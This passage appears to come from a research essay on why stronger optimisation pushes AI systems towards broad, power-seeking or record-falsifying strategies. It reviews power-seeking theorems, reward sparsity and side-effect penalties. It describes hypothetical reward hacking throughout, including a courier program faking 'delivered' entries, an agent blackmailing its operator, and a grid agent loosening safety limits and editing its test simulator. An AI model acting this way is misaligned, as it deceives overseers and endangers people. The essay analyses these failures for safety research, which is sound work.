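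Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and at step 40 the program persuades the operator to leave the room and seize control of a bank. Steps 41 to 100 then score 0, and whatever happens at the bank comes too late to change the score. Power outside the room therefore can't help the program score higher, however clever it is. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the same room, door and time limit.

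This reasoning protects people only if the program's learned model of its world agrees with it. That model might treat the reward as the number the operator types, or as the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers have always matched, so the program cannot tell from experience which model is right. If it learns the second, it might trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory.

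Cohen and colleagues respond by making the program favour explanations that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. An explanation that needs ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten additional cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. They hope that an explanation in which outside events affect the reward has to keep track of those events, and so needs more memory than one that ignores them until the episode is over.

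Their proof that the program eventually stops having any use for outside power rests on two main assumptions:

- The program's candidate explanations include the true one, and its candidate descriptions of a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes, include an accurate one.
- Any sufficiently accurate explanation in which the program can affect its reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true explanation.

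The first assumption requires so many candidates that no real computer could run the program. The second has only slight support. On a public leaderboard for game-playing agents, those that scored above the median used more memory in larger environments. The proof also describes what probably happens in the long run, if β is small enough. The researchers offer only informal reasons to expect safe behaviour before then.

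The operator is still in the room and still awards the points, so the program gains from convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can find and fix this fault by trial and error, because it does not lead the program to seek power. They take more seriously the possibility of blackmail, in which the program threatens to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They answer that the program can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defence works against an open threat, but less well if the operator does not realise that some harmless-looking errand is part of the threat.

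### Stating the scope and allowing failure

Few ordinary jobs justify a sealed room, but the courier firm can at least write down the scope of the task. It could set all four boundaries in a few lines by telling the program to use only drivers on the booking list, contact only those drivers and the addressee, read the tracking record but never edit it, and stop at six in the evening.

A system that follows instructions can learn from a scope statement which strategies the firm intends, and the scorer can check whether the program kept to them. But the statement leaves every strategy within the program's reach. If the firm writes it into the prompt but trains the program only on the "delivered" entry, a false "yes" gets as much reward in training as before.

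The statement should also say what the program may do when it cannot deliver the parcel, and that option should score better than a false entry. Suppose a delivery scores 1, and the firm catches one false entry in five and scores it 0. A false entry then has an expected score of 0.8. If an honest report of failure scores 0, a program that cannot deliver the parcel scores best by making a false entry. The firm could score an honest report at 0.85, but a delivery would then score only 0.15 more. With an even chance of delivery, trying before reporting failure would add 0.075 points on average, so a penalty larger than that for the driver's time would make it better to give up at once.

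Penalising the lie works better. If the program loses 5 points for a detected false entry, the expected score for a false entry is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5, or −0.2. An honest report then needs to earn only 0.1 points, and an even chance of delivery is worth 0.45 points to the program. These figures assume that the firm's checks catch a fixed share of false entries. A program that learned which entries the firm checks could score higher by falsifying only the others.

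"Never lose" had the opposite flaw, since refusing to play earned the full score. A failure option has to score lower than success and higher than a false claim of success. Murphy suggested, only as future work, letting the program skip a turn. This follows similar reasoning on a smaller scale, because it would give a program with no good move something harmless to do.

### Open-ended assistants and blocked shortcuts

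A general assistant is useful because people can ask it for things that nobody anticipated, so its designers cannot list the actions it may take. A rule such as "write only to the addressee" can cover any number of messages without listing them, but the same action can be right in one case and wrong in another. The parcel program might write to a depot clerk to ask whether the label is legible, or to persuade the clerk to sign for the parcel. Both messages use the same tool and go to the same person, so a rule against writing to clerks would stop both. A rule against writing to anyone except drivers and the addressee would also stop the program from telling the caretaker about a broken lift.

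Krueger and colleagues consider it intractable in real settings to assign the right reward to every possible means of reaching a goal. People can instead judge examples and train a scorer on their judgements, but then the system can also raise its score by changing what people approve of. Side-effect penalties lower a strategy's score for its impact on the world, so no one has to list forbidden actions.

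Blocking a strategy also doesn't remove the reward for it. Suppose the firm removes the program's permission to edit the tracking record but still awards a point whenever the entry is "yes". If one attempt in 10,000 gets past the block, and the program makes one attempt in each of 100,000 training episodes, it will succeed about ten times, and training will reinforce what it did each time. If the block never fails, the attempts only waste time, and training may gradually remove them. But a program that plans ahead would still have a reason to use a weakness in the block if it found one.

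The door of the sealed room is safer in this respect because, besides being a barrier, it affects the score: the program loses every remaining point if it opens the door. The courier firm could do something similar by awarding the point for a code that only the addressee has, instead of for the "delivered" entry. A false "yes" would then earn nothing. The program might still phone the addressee and ask for the code before the parcel arrived.

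## Why stronger optimisation shifts from narrow to broad strategies

The parcel program can deliver the parcel or write a false "yes" into the record. Let N be the set of its narrow strategies, S the set of all its available strategies, and V(s) the expected score of a strategy s. Since S contains everything in N,

max of V(s) over S ≥ max of V(s) over N

Extra options can't lower the best score, because the program can always ignore them.

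This inequality holds for every task, including harmless ones, and its two sides may be equal, so it doesn't show that the best strategy is broad. A program that picks chess moves for an engine to rate gains nothing from also being able to write letters, as long as the letters can't affect the ratings. The best strategy is broad only if narrow strategies can't score above some limit and a broad strategy can. Even then, training might not find that strategy.

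### Targets that always leave something to gain

Events outside a narrow strategy's control often limit how well it can do, however skilfully it is carried out. Suppose perfect routing and booking would deliver 99 per cent of parcels by evening. The rest fail because the addressee is out, a road floods or a driver falls ill. To prevent those failures, the program has to act on the addressee, the road or the driver.

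Under an instruction never to fail, or to deliver "as surely as possible", every reduction in the chance of failure is worth something. Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent removes nine-tenths of the failures, and raising it to 99.99 per cent removes nine-tenths of the rest. Further improvement is possible as long as any chance of failure remains.

Even a modest target can leave this problem in place. Suppose the firm asks only that at least 95 of the next 100 parcels arrive, and gives one point if they do. A program that delivers 99 per cent of parcels will meet this target about 99.95 times in 100, but it can still gain by reducing the small chance of failure that remains. The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* names this problem in its title. A system with an unremarkable target can still work without limit to reduce the uncertainty about reaching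 it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to find a related tendency: even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance. To escape the problem, the firm would have to give full marks to any plan with, say, a 95 per cent chance of success, and nothing extra for a better one.

But the gains shrink quickly. The step from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 0.009 points per parcel, and the next adds 0.0009. A program that loses no points by using broad strategies will still use them, but a small loss would be enough to stop it.

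### Finding a one-in-a-million strategy

As with the edited tracking record, selection can bring out a strategy that a system almost never uses. Suppose one attempt in a million follows a broad strategy that scores higher than every narrow one, and the firm keeps the highest-scoring of n independent attempts. The chance that it keeps a broad one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

| Attempts | Chance that the best one is broad |
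|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

Ordinary testing is therefore a poor guide. If the firm inspects 1,000 attempts and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as three in a thousand, because a program with that rate would pass the test about one time in 20. Even a far larger test that correctly put the rate at one in a million would be falsely reassuring if the firm then kept the best of ten million attempts.

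Selection also improves narrow work, but only up to the highest score narrow work can reach. Suppose narrow attempts have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, and the broad strategy scores 1. The best of 1,000 narrow attempts then averages about 0.989, so narrow work has only about 0.001 left to gain. Going from 1,000 attempts to ten million raises the expected best score by about 0.011, and roughly nine-tenths of that gain comes from the broad strategy, though someone watching only the score would see steady progress.

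The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. Attempts by one model tend to repeat the same patterns and miss the same strategies, so a million of them may cover fewer strategies than a million independent attempts would. If the program cannot produce the broad strategy at all, the chance of finding it stays at zero however many attempts the firm makes.

### The cost that keeps a narrow strategy best

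So far the broad strategy has been free. Let v be the best narrow score, and suppose broad strategy i scores bᵢ but costs cᵢ, through effort, penalties or the risk of detection. A narrow strategy stays best as long as

cᵢ ≥ bᵢ − v for every i

In words, each broad strategy must cost at least as much as its advantage over the best narrow one.

For the parcels, the best possible score is 1 and narrow work reaches 0.99, so a penalty of 0.01 is enough to remove any advantage from a broad strategy. For any score with a maximum, the penalty needed shrinks as honest work gets closer to that maximum. Scores without a maximum are much harder to protect. In the example of winning as many chess games as possible in a day, perfect play brought at most ten wins and writing to the results file brought a million, so the penalty for writing to the file would have to be 999,990 wins.

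The condition has to hold for every broad strategy, including those nobody has thought of. Better abilities help meet it by raising the narrow score, but they also make broad strategies easier and less risky. A program that writes more persuasively needs fewer messages to win over a depot clerk, and one that understands the firm's checks is less likely to fail them.

Stronger selection favours broad strategies only if at least one of them still scores above the narrow ceiling after its penalty. Otherwise it favours narrow ones. Suppose the one-in-a-million broad strategy has a penalty of 0.0105, so that it scores 0.9895, just below the narrow ceiling of 0.99. If it turns up among 1,000 attempts, it will win about 60 per cent of the time, because in those cases no narrow strategy has come close enough to the ceiling to beat it. Among a million attempts, at least one narrow strategy is practically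 certain to beat it.

### Variables the score leaves out

A bad consequence deters the program only if it lowers the score. If a false entry embarrasses the firm but the score doesn't measure embarrassment, the embarrassment won't deter the program. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them. Russell compared this to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for.

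The unscored variables go to extremes because they share resources with the scored ones. Suppose the firm scores deliveries per day and leaves out the drivers' rest. Rest takes time away from deliveries, so the highest-scoring plan includes none. The program would leave the colour of the vans alone, because colour doesn't compete with deliveries. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says that Russell's remark isn't obviously true if the scored variables need only reach ordinary values. A firm that wants 20 deliveries by evening may get them with time to spare for lunch. This objection is fair, but it weakens if the firm also wants those 20 deliveries to be as certain as possible, since a driver who stops for lunch might come back late.

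*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the remark mathematically. The world is described by L attributes, and people prefer more of each. Increasing any attribute uses more of the limited resources they all share, so only some combinations are possible. A robot receives a score that depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. It changes the world step by step until it reaches the highest possible score, or keeps increasing the score without end.

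The first result is that if this process settles, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the robot could still increase its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise a scored one, so the process would not have settled.

They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the service starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to the scored attributes, the total rises to 20, when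 all four stand at 5, and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the system stops with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the others, a total of about 14.1. The score rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

The second, stronger result is that total value eventually falls below any given level. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one ignored attribute can fall low enough. In the recommendation example, the damage is limited because well-being cannot fall below zero. That limit would disappear if well-being could become deeply negative and each further loss slightly increased revenue.

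These conclusions hold whatever method the robot uses, but they rest on three strong assumptions: all the attributes compete for the same resources, the score always rewards a further increase, and the robot optimises one fixed score to the end. The second assumption fails for the firm's "delivered" entry, which can't rise any further once it is "yes". If that "yes" is certain, the program gains nothing by taking more from the drivers.

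Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a person who can replace the score at regular intervals. They assume that the robot wastes nothing, because a robot that might wreck an ignored attribute for a tiny gain would have to be switched off at once. The person can then score whichever attributes currently bring the most value for the resources they use, and the total will rise for a while. In the example, the person should score revenue and engagement at first, then step in when all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change the score.

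Adding more variables to the score can also go wrong, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows with a small example. An agent can reach a final goal worth a large reward M, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can do so again. On the way to the goal, it passes through an intermediate state that is useful only as a step towards it, but the designers mistakenly give that state a reward of M/20. Suppose each full round takes 1,000 steps. Reaching the goal repeatedly then earns about M/1,000 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 per step, 50 times as much. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore never goes to the goal, though a weak optimiser might never detect the difference in reward.

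### Counting reward functions in Pac-Man

Russell's remark concerns a score that leaves something out. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask more broadly what the best policies have in common across all possible scores. They fix an environment, including what each action leads to, and leave the rewards unspecified.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with the video game Pac-Man. The player is about to meet a ghost. Going left means immediate death, and going right lets the player end up with either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, assigned in any order, instead of the game's usual points.

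| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

The player should stay alive in four of the six cases because two of the three outcomes require it, although no case rewards survival as such. If 1,000 outcomes required staying alive and one was death, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 cases.

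This shuffling gives "most reward functions" its exact meaning. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all the functions made by reassigning its numbers to the states, a collection they call an orbit. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members count for it as against it. Because this definition only counts functions, it requires no assumption about how likely each one is.

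They define the power of a state, roughly, as the average score that the best policy could achieve from it over a range of reward functions. Suppose each final outcome has a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with only one outcome available can expect a value of 1/2. If it can choose between two, it can expect 2/3, and with k outcomes it can expect k/(k + 1). More options therefore mean more power in this sense, even if the agent uses only one.

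How far ahead the agent looks also matters. At a discount rate of 0, the number of outcomes beyond the next state makes no difference. The results about shutdown apply at the opposite limit, where the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so the reward it collects on the way to a long-run outcome doesn't matter. A shutdown state that the agent can't leave is then one outcome among many, and for most reward functions the best policy avoids it. "Never lose at chess" is an exception, because a system that is switched off never loses.

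Turner and colleagues describe limits to their theorems. The smaller set of outcomes must have a matching copy inside the larger one, and irregular randomness in the environment can break the match. In one of their examples, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner also withdrew an earlier, broader claim in a post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he admitted that one of the links he had shown between power and useful means was "a bit tautological".

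A system can also keep its options open without pursuing a broad strategy, as a Pac-Man player does by staying alive. Counting outcomes favours broad strategies only if most of the outcomes the system can reach lie outside its task. The conveyor-belt program has only two buttons, so it can't reach any outside outcomes. A system that can send messages, spend money and run software can reach far more outcomes involving other people and machines than outcomes that stay within parcel delivery, so the argument favours broad strategies there.

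### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Real training seldom produces the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition they call retargetability. They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and picks outcomes with certain probabilities. Let A contain death, and let B contain the cherry and the apple. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes it favour A can be shuffled into one that makes it favour B. If each setting that favours A has n such counterparts, and no two of these settings share a counterpart, then in every orbit the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1.

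The table is an example with n = 2. Death is best in two rows. In each of them, swapping death's value with the cherry's gives one counterpart, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. Together, these swaps produce the other four rows.

Many procedures other than maximising meet the condition. A player who always picks the worst outcome is retargetable, because swapping the values changes which outcome is worst. So is a player controlled by a dial from 1 to 6 who chooses death only when the dial is at 1. A player who picks an outcome at random also meets the condition, surviving two times in three whatever the rewards are. A player who always walks into the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes the outcome.

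The random player can "tend to seek power" without trying to. It has no plan and no interest in staying alive, but it usually survives because most outcomes involve survival. The result is therefore general, but it can't show by itself that a system will work to keep its options or resist someone who tries to take them away.

Turner and Tadepalli link the condition to training through *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects treasure and rarely receives points. DQN, an older learning method, can't get out of the first room, so changing the rewards in other rooms doesn't affect what it learns. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms. If it trains a player to stay in the first room for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword in a later room. If we swap the two values, the method trains a player to leave and fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate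 that better methods will generally be more retargetable, because people value a training method that works for many different tasks.

This would explain why optimisation pressure matters so much. Weak training may fail to produce power-seeking behaviour even where a reward function favours it, because the agent can't learn the long series of actions it requires. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that anyone will build dangerous systems. Their results don't apply if a procedure can't be retargeted, and are less worrying if the rewards can change only its immediate actions, not the final outcomes. Power-seeking may also be harmless in a system that shares people's interests.

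### Random rewards and chosen ones

Counting every shuffled reward function equally is an odd way to predict what engineers will build, because they don't assign values to Pac-Man's death and the cherry at random. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. People want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and a theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers need to use some judgement. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but answer that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this may be true, but it still needs an argument.

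In a forum discussion involving Elstner, one participant said that the theorems show what to expect when choosing among a collection of agents, which is weaker than showing that a particular trained agent will probably seek power. Someone replied that this was true of Turner's own work, but that Victoria Krakovna had since extended the theorems towards individual trained agents. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that although reward changes a network during training, the network won't necessarily maximise reward in new situations.

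Even with random goals, the theorems prove less than people sometimes claim. According to Thorstad, Gallow's analysis supports a general tendency only towards keeping options open, keeping one's present goals, and leaving less to chance. It does not support a general tendency towards gathering resources or gaining power over people. Showing that either follows from a particular goal requires further claims about that goal and the situation.

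Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, supply an argument of the kind Thorstad asks for. They try to show that choosing a safe score is hard even for a designer who is trying. In their model, the designer describes what people want before the agent learns how the world works. The agent then finds the highest-scoring outcome it can bring about. The designer can't tell in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the description has to rank a great many of them correctly. Under their assumptions, the number of bits of information it must contain is at least

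(1 / p) · D_KL( Bern(v) ‖ Bern(q) )

p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and v is the lowest acceptable value of the result. q is roughly the value an agent would produce by expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal. D_KL compares two biased coins, one landing heads with probability v and the other with probability q. The designer has to specify more when any given outcome is less often attainable and when arbitrary goals lead to worse results.

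The amount of information required depends on p, v and q. With p at one in a million, v at 0.9 and q at 0.01, the bound is about 5.5 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, which designers can easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach impossible amounts because they suppose that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, which means an astronomically small q in their formula. They also assume that what people think of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. In an extension, people's judgements carry over within groups of similar outcomes but never between groups. Human preferences probably have more structure than that, since a simple principle such as "don't cause a blackout" covers outcomes that differ in every other respect.

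Their example of an electricity grid is more persuasive than the bound. A programming agent maintains the grid's software, and its score depends on the number of outages and on regular tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the outages, and changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a disastrous blackout grows. Thorstad objects that some threats in theoretical models have simple technical fixes, and this one does too, since the operator could lock the simulator. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually fix any particular failure once they know about it, but say there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

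In their model, the danger comes entirely from competence. An agent acting at random would struggle to get a single change to the grid's software accepted. They also prove that, under a mild condition, an agent with even very little information about what people want can do somewhat better than a wholly uninformed policy, if it optimises gently enough and stays close to such a policy. Quantilisers, which choose at random from the better options instead of taking the best, rest on a similar idea. In the model, the designer sets the score only once, at the start, so it doesn't cover systems that keep asking people what they want.

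### Finding power useful and seizing it

Even if power would help with most goals, an agent may not try to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates several claims that people often conflate: that power would make many goals easier to achieve, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The most alarming predictions need the last claim. Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with states, which seek power without necessarily destroying all their rivals.

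In terms of the cost condition, these critics are claiming that an agent that cares about other people counts harm to them against a strategy. More drastic strategies do more harm, so the agent might send an unauthorised message but never threaten anyone. The argument for broad strategies then fails for the worst of them, as long as the agent's concern for people outweighs what it would gain.

Thorstad thinks language models give some reason to expect such concern. Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, which he notes is far from the best model. It refused on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm. He concludes that the model understood the badly worded goal as a person would have meant it.

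The exchange is good evidence that a model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had the tools to carry out a less obvious plan and had spent many episodes being rewarded only for results. Moral understanding restrains a system only if it affects which action the system chooses, and a score based only on results doesn't reward that. Such training could leave existing scruples intact if the system never finds a broad strategy that increases its reward, but if it does find one, the reward favours setting those scruples aside.

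## What a sparse reward leaves open, and what training can find

Suppose a chess player has 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns, against an opponent who always answers the same position in the same way. The player can then play the game in 30⁴⁰, or about 10⁵⁹, ways. If the score shows only a win or a loss, each game gives the training process at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A teacher who names the right move at every turn gives about 4.9 bits per move, or 196 bits per game, which is enough to single out one sequence among the 10⁵⁹. A win shows only that one sequence works, not which of the 40 moves mattered or what else would have worked.

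In ordinary chess this does no harm, because all 10⁵⁹ sequences consist of legal moves. But if the player had a thirty-first option at every turn, writing "win" into the results file, about 73 per cent of all possible sequences would use it at least once, and a score read from the file would count every one of those as a win. A teacher who names a chess move at every turn excludes them all, even without ever having thought about the file.

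A pass-or-fail score rarely gives training even one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, points out that the score carries a full bit only when half of the attempts succeed. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the average is about 0.01 bits, because nearly every result is an expected failure. The essay compares this with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Each token can supply up to 16 bits early in pretraining and perhaps 3 bits later. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a pass or a fail receives less than 0.0001 bits per token.

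According to the essay, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Much of the information in pretraining is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website, while success or failure nearly always matters to the task. Even so, a few bits can't specify a long piece of behaviour or teach it from nothing. The rest has to come from the initial policy and the environment.

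### Which goals survive training

*Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* (apparently by Ross Nordby, who also seems to have written the chess example) applies this counting to goals. A trained model might be pursuing any goal that would have led it to score well in training. Each graded output rules out the goals that would have produced a different output. A language model is graded on each of trillions of tokens, so few unintended goals remain, and those that do share most of the intended behaviour. Giving an agent one score at the end of a long task rules out far fewer goals.

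A parcel program whose training days all ended in genuine deliveries might be aiming for delivered parcels, "yes" entries, or addressees who stop complaining. The score could not distinguish these goals because they produced the same behaviour on every training day. They would lead to different behaviour once the program found that it could write the "yes" itself.

We can't tell how likely each goal is by counting the goals that fit, just as we couldn't by counting reward functions. Training might strongly favour one simple goal among thousands that fit. More grades also don't help if they all contain the same mistake. A trillion readings from a badly placed location tag would teach the program to produce readings that score well, even when it hasn't done the intended task.

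Dense grades constrain behaviour less in situations unlike those in training, as Nordby acknowledges in the post. A predictor might come to contain an inner search process with its own goal, which predicts very well on familiar text and does something else on unfamiliar text. Nordby considered this possible but difficult. Every step towards such a process would have to improve the predictions, the process would have to beat all the simpler ways of predicting, and it would need to acquire its goal early while already being capable enough to hide it. He expected densely trained models to fail on unfamiliar inputs mostly by producing nonsense, and much less by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, but he had little evidence for this and asked other people to test it.

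### Instrumentality

His other argument concerns the steps on the way to a reward. He calls a policy more instrumental the more it takes steps that it does not value in themselves in order to reach a later goal. He describes several kinds of training along this scale:

- A next-token predictor gets its grade immediately, against a text that somebody has already written. Making the prediction is all there is to do, and nothing it does beforehand in the world would help.
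- A model writes a long passage, a critic rates it, and the early tokens get some of the credit for the later ones. The model now has a reason to choose early words that set up later words the critic will like.
- A model has to cross a physical environment, collect clues and trick gatekeepers before it makes a prediction, and loses points if it never makes one. Its final output is the same as the simple predictor's, but almost everything it does is instrumental.
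- A game-playing agent gets a reward only after thousands of steps, so nearly its whole policy has to consist of intermediate steps.

The model with the gatekeepers is the most informative of these because it shows that we can infer little from a harmless final task about what a system had to learn to reach it. Tricking a gatekeeper takes the same skills as persuading a depot clerk to sign for a parcel. By contrast, a model with very low instrumentality has no reason to disguise its reasoning or work against the people who try to correct it, because doing so is useful only for something that comes later.

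A model with low instrumentality can still take the future into account. A predictor may infer the ending of a detective story in order to predict the next word, without doing anything to bring that ending about.

This argument depends more on how distant the goal is than on how sparse the reward is. A program that is rewarded every minute has the same reason to take preparatory steps, provided its earlier actions also get credit for later rewards. The task must also vary as well as being long. If every day brought the same parcel, streets and drivers, the program could score perfectly by repeating 30 memorised commands, without any internal representation of a delivery. Once roads close and drivers call in sick, memorised commands fail, and training favours policies that choose actions for their later effects. Instrumentality should therefore come from long tasks in a varied world, which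 are also the tasks that people most want to hand over.

### When the search finds nothing

Nordby gives equal weight to an opposing effect, which is that a sparse reward can keep training from finding any successful strategy. He imagines a two-legged robot in a simulator that gets a reward only for climbing a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. If training ever succeeded, the robot might walk there, or it might exploit an error in the simulated physics to fling itself across the map. But a robot that can't yet stand up will almost certainly never reach the mountain, so it will have no reward to learn from.

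Suppose success takes 20 correct steps in a row, and an untrained program gets each one right one time in ten. On average, it would succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, so at a million attempts per second the first success would take about three million years.

When rewards are sparse, a model can fail repeatedly without learning anything. GRPO, a common method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt scores zero, they all equal the average and the network does not change.

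This barrier blocks long broad strategies as well as long narrow ones, since a fraud that takes 20 correct steps is as hard to find by chance as a delivery that takes 20. It does not block short ones. If a single command writes "yes" into the tracking record and the program issues that command on one attempt in ten, it will find the false entry within about ten attempts and may never find the delivery. An unguided search therefore favours whatever is quickest to find, which may well lie outside the task if the bounds are loose.

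*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a practical case of this barrier, in which a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was trained to repair bugs in real software. Nearly every group of attempts scored zero throughout training. Earlier fixes had kept the run from collapsing, but when it ended after 146 steps, only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test. The model had not learned to repair any bugs it could not repair before. It had about 280 bugs to practise on, and each attempt of about ten commands received a single score, which did not show which command had helped.

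Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied the barrier in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a puzzle whose difficulty they could control. The model sees a list of connections that form a star, with several arms leading out from a centre, and has to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Their small language model never solved a star with ten arms of ten points each. Its success rate stayed at zero under ordinary training on results and under three methods from recent research, two of which are meant to give credit to individual steps.

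The step-by-step methods failed because a reward designed to be dense can still be zero everywhere. These methods rate a step by finishing the puzzle many times from before it and from after it, then comparing the success rates. When every attempt fails, both rates are zero and the step gets no credit. Using a stronger model to finish the puzzles produced some credit for at least half of the steps, but the trained model then often filled its answers with repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger model was too unlike the one being trained.

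When half of the training puzzles were easier ones, with five arms of five points each, the model learned to solve the large stars as well, from final results alone. The easier puzzles had to exercise the skill that the large stars required. When they had only two arms, the model learned to check two arms and stop, and when their arms were very short, it learned to look the answer up in the list. Neither habit helped with the large stars.

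The same effect could let training find broad strategies. A model that never falsifies a record on a hard task might learn the parts of that strategy on easy ones, and testing the original model would not reveal this. After training only on the five-armed stars, one of Prakash and Buvanesh's models solved about 65 per cent of the ten-armed ones.

### The dispute about guidance

Nordby concluded that a sparse, distant reward works only if something guides the search, and that the impressive results with such rewards had all relied on a lot of structure, such as a good model of the environment. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought this clearly applied to known techniques, but that future systems might build a model of any part of the world, including themselves, and invent their own intermediate rewards. They could then solve hard problems in unexpected ways without human guidance.

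Nordby replied that those techniques would be guidance too. He placed training methods on a scale by how much they steer the search. At one end, an imaginary computer with unlimited power tries every possible policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Nordby considers this prospect horrifying, but nobody can run such a search. At the other end is supervised prediction, where every output has a known right answer.

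MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and other games without being told the rules, lies between supervised prediction and brute-force search. Nordby puts it nearer to supervised prediction because the game and the program's model of it direct the search. A search guided by a strong language model would also lie in between, and he accepts that it might become superhuman at open-ended tasks. He argues that people could still guess much better where it would go than where the brute-force search would.

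Byrnes argued that a search can be guided well enough to be useful and still be unpredictable. Nobody can tell from MuZero's source code which chess strategies it will discover, and nobody could have foreseen from the structure of the human brain that a civilisation of humans would invent nuclear weapons. Nordby agreed. He had meant that people can know the scope of MuZero's search without knowing its strategies, so they can be confident that it won't start deceiving anyone about chess. He added that improved versions in a fully general environment would be more worrying.

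Little disagreement remained about either point by the end, but Byrnes's two examples support different conclusions. MuZero surprises people only on the board, because its model contains only the board, so it fits Nordby's claim about scope. Human civilisation surprised everyone with its effects on the whole world, because people can learn about any part of the world. Civilisation is a loose comparison because it is not a program trained on one score, but it is closer than MuZero to a system guided by a language model.

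Chess is also far from the typical sparse task because MuZero plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is. Even two very weak players sometimes produce a winner, so the program gets useful scores from the start and keeps getting them as it improves. A parcel program has no opponent of equal strength to keep its success rate near one half. To succeed at all, it needs knowledge about streets, people and software, and the same knowledge makes it possible to persuade a clerk or edit a record. In an open environment, then, guidance may let the search reach beyond the task rather than narrow it.

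### What a pretrained model already covers

Today that knowledge mostly comes from pretraining. The untrained program needed 10²⁰ attempts because it got each of 20 steps right one time in ten. If a pretrained model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right nine times in ten, it succeeds 12 per cent of the time. Pretraining improves the odds in this way for any strategy that people have written about, and they have written a great deal about cheating, forged records and persuasion.

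*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the starting probability matters. The researchers rewarded several models only for producing one exact film quotation, and counted how often each model produced it before and after training.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
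| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, after seeing the quotation in examples | 42.8% | 100% |

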